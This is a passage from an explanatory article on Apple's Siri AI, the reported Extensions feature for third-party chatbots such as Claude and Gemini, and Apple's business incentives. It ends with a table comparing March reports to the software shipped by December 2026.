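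Apple CEO John Ternus spoke in November about agentic AI tools and their risks. That subject is closer to App Intents than to Extensions, because a mistaken action, such as sending a message to the wrong person, can do harm that a poor answer to a simple question cannot. It would matter for Extensions mainly if outside chatbots could operate other apps, but in pdfu's Model Delegation demonstration, Siri AI added the reminder itself. Ternus's remarks are therefore weak evidence about whether Apple still plans to open Siri to other chatbots.

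### Whether a better Siri makes Extensions less useful

Siri AI now does much of what Apple added ChatGPT to Siri for in 2024, so a second chatbot adds little for someone who wants a recipe or the date of the next eclipse.

Federico Viticci, who founded MacStories, a site about Apple, goes further and sees Siri AI itself as a threat to chatbot apps. Siri AI has advantages that no chatbot maker can copy on an iPhone. People can open it by holding the side button, swiping down from the top of the screen or touching a photo and choosing Ask Siri. It can also search messages and emails for details such as a hotel confirmation number, whereas a chatbot app normally needs the user to supply the email.

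The threat is probably greatest for the free versions of chatbot apps, which many people open for quick questions. It is smaller for paid plans, since a person who pays for Claude to write software or work through long documents is unlikely to cancel just because Siri can find a hotel booking. In June, Gurman judged Siri AI to be about six months behind the leading chatbots, a gap that matters more for difficult work than for everyday questions.

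Those subscribers are also the people who would still find Extensions useful. They might want Claude to make a spreadsheet file, which Siri AI could not do in September, or prefer the way a particular model writes. They could open the Claude app instead, so Extensions would mostly save them a step. This would help when someone is driving or cooking, but it is a smaller benefit than filling the gaps in the old Siri.

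A person who reaches Apple's daily limit has a new reason to want another chatbot easily available. Apple would also save on computing, because Anthropic or Google would pay to answer the questions sent to its own chatbot. But if the limits persuade people to buy a larger iCloud+ plan, Apple has a reason to keep their requests in Siri, because it would receive the full price of that plan but a commission of at most 30 percent on a chatbot subscription.

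A better Siri therefore gives Apple less reason to offer Extensions. Apple no longer depends on outside chatbots for basic competence, so it can wait. Chatbot makers have more reason to want the feature than they did in March, because Siri AI now competes with them for the questions people ask most often.

### The March claims and the released software

The table compares the main claims from March 26 and 29 with Apple's software in early December. "Found in code only" means that pdfu demonstrated an interface that ordinary users cannot reach. "Partly shipped" is generous for the Settings menu, because a heading with ChatGPT beneath it existed before Gurman's report.

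| Reported in March | Position in early December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A Siri app would take typed and spoken requests and keep past conversations | Apple released it with iOS 27 as part of Siri AI, which is still in beta | Shipped |
| Users would choose chatbots under Extensions in Settings | The menu exists, with ChatGPT as its only entry | Partly shipped |
| Claude, Gemini and other installed chatbots would answer through Siri and the Siri app | People can use only ChatGPT; pdfu showed Claude working through Model Delegation | Found in code only |
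| Chatbot makers would join through one system by updating their apps | Model Delegation could serve this purpose, but Apple has not announced access for other companies | Found in code only |
| The system would come to iPhones, iPads and Macs with the version 27 releases | iOS 27 and macOS 27 contain the interfaces, but no public feature uses them to add other chatbots | Found in code only |
| Outside chatbots would also work in other Apple Intelligence features | ChatGPT remains in Writing Tools, and Apple has announced no additions | Not seen |
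| The App Store would have an Extensions section, with links from Settings | Apple has opened no such section; Gurman said in June that it existed but was not public | Not seen |
| ChatGPT would stop being the only outside chatbot in Siri | It is still the only one | Not seen |
| Apple would announce the system on June 8 | Apple announced the Siri app that day, but not Extensions | Not seen |
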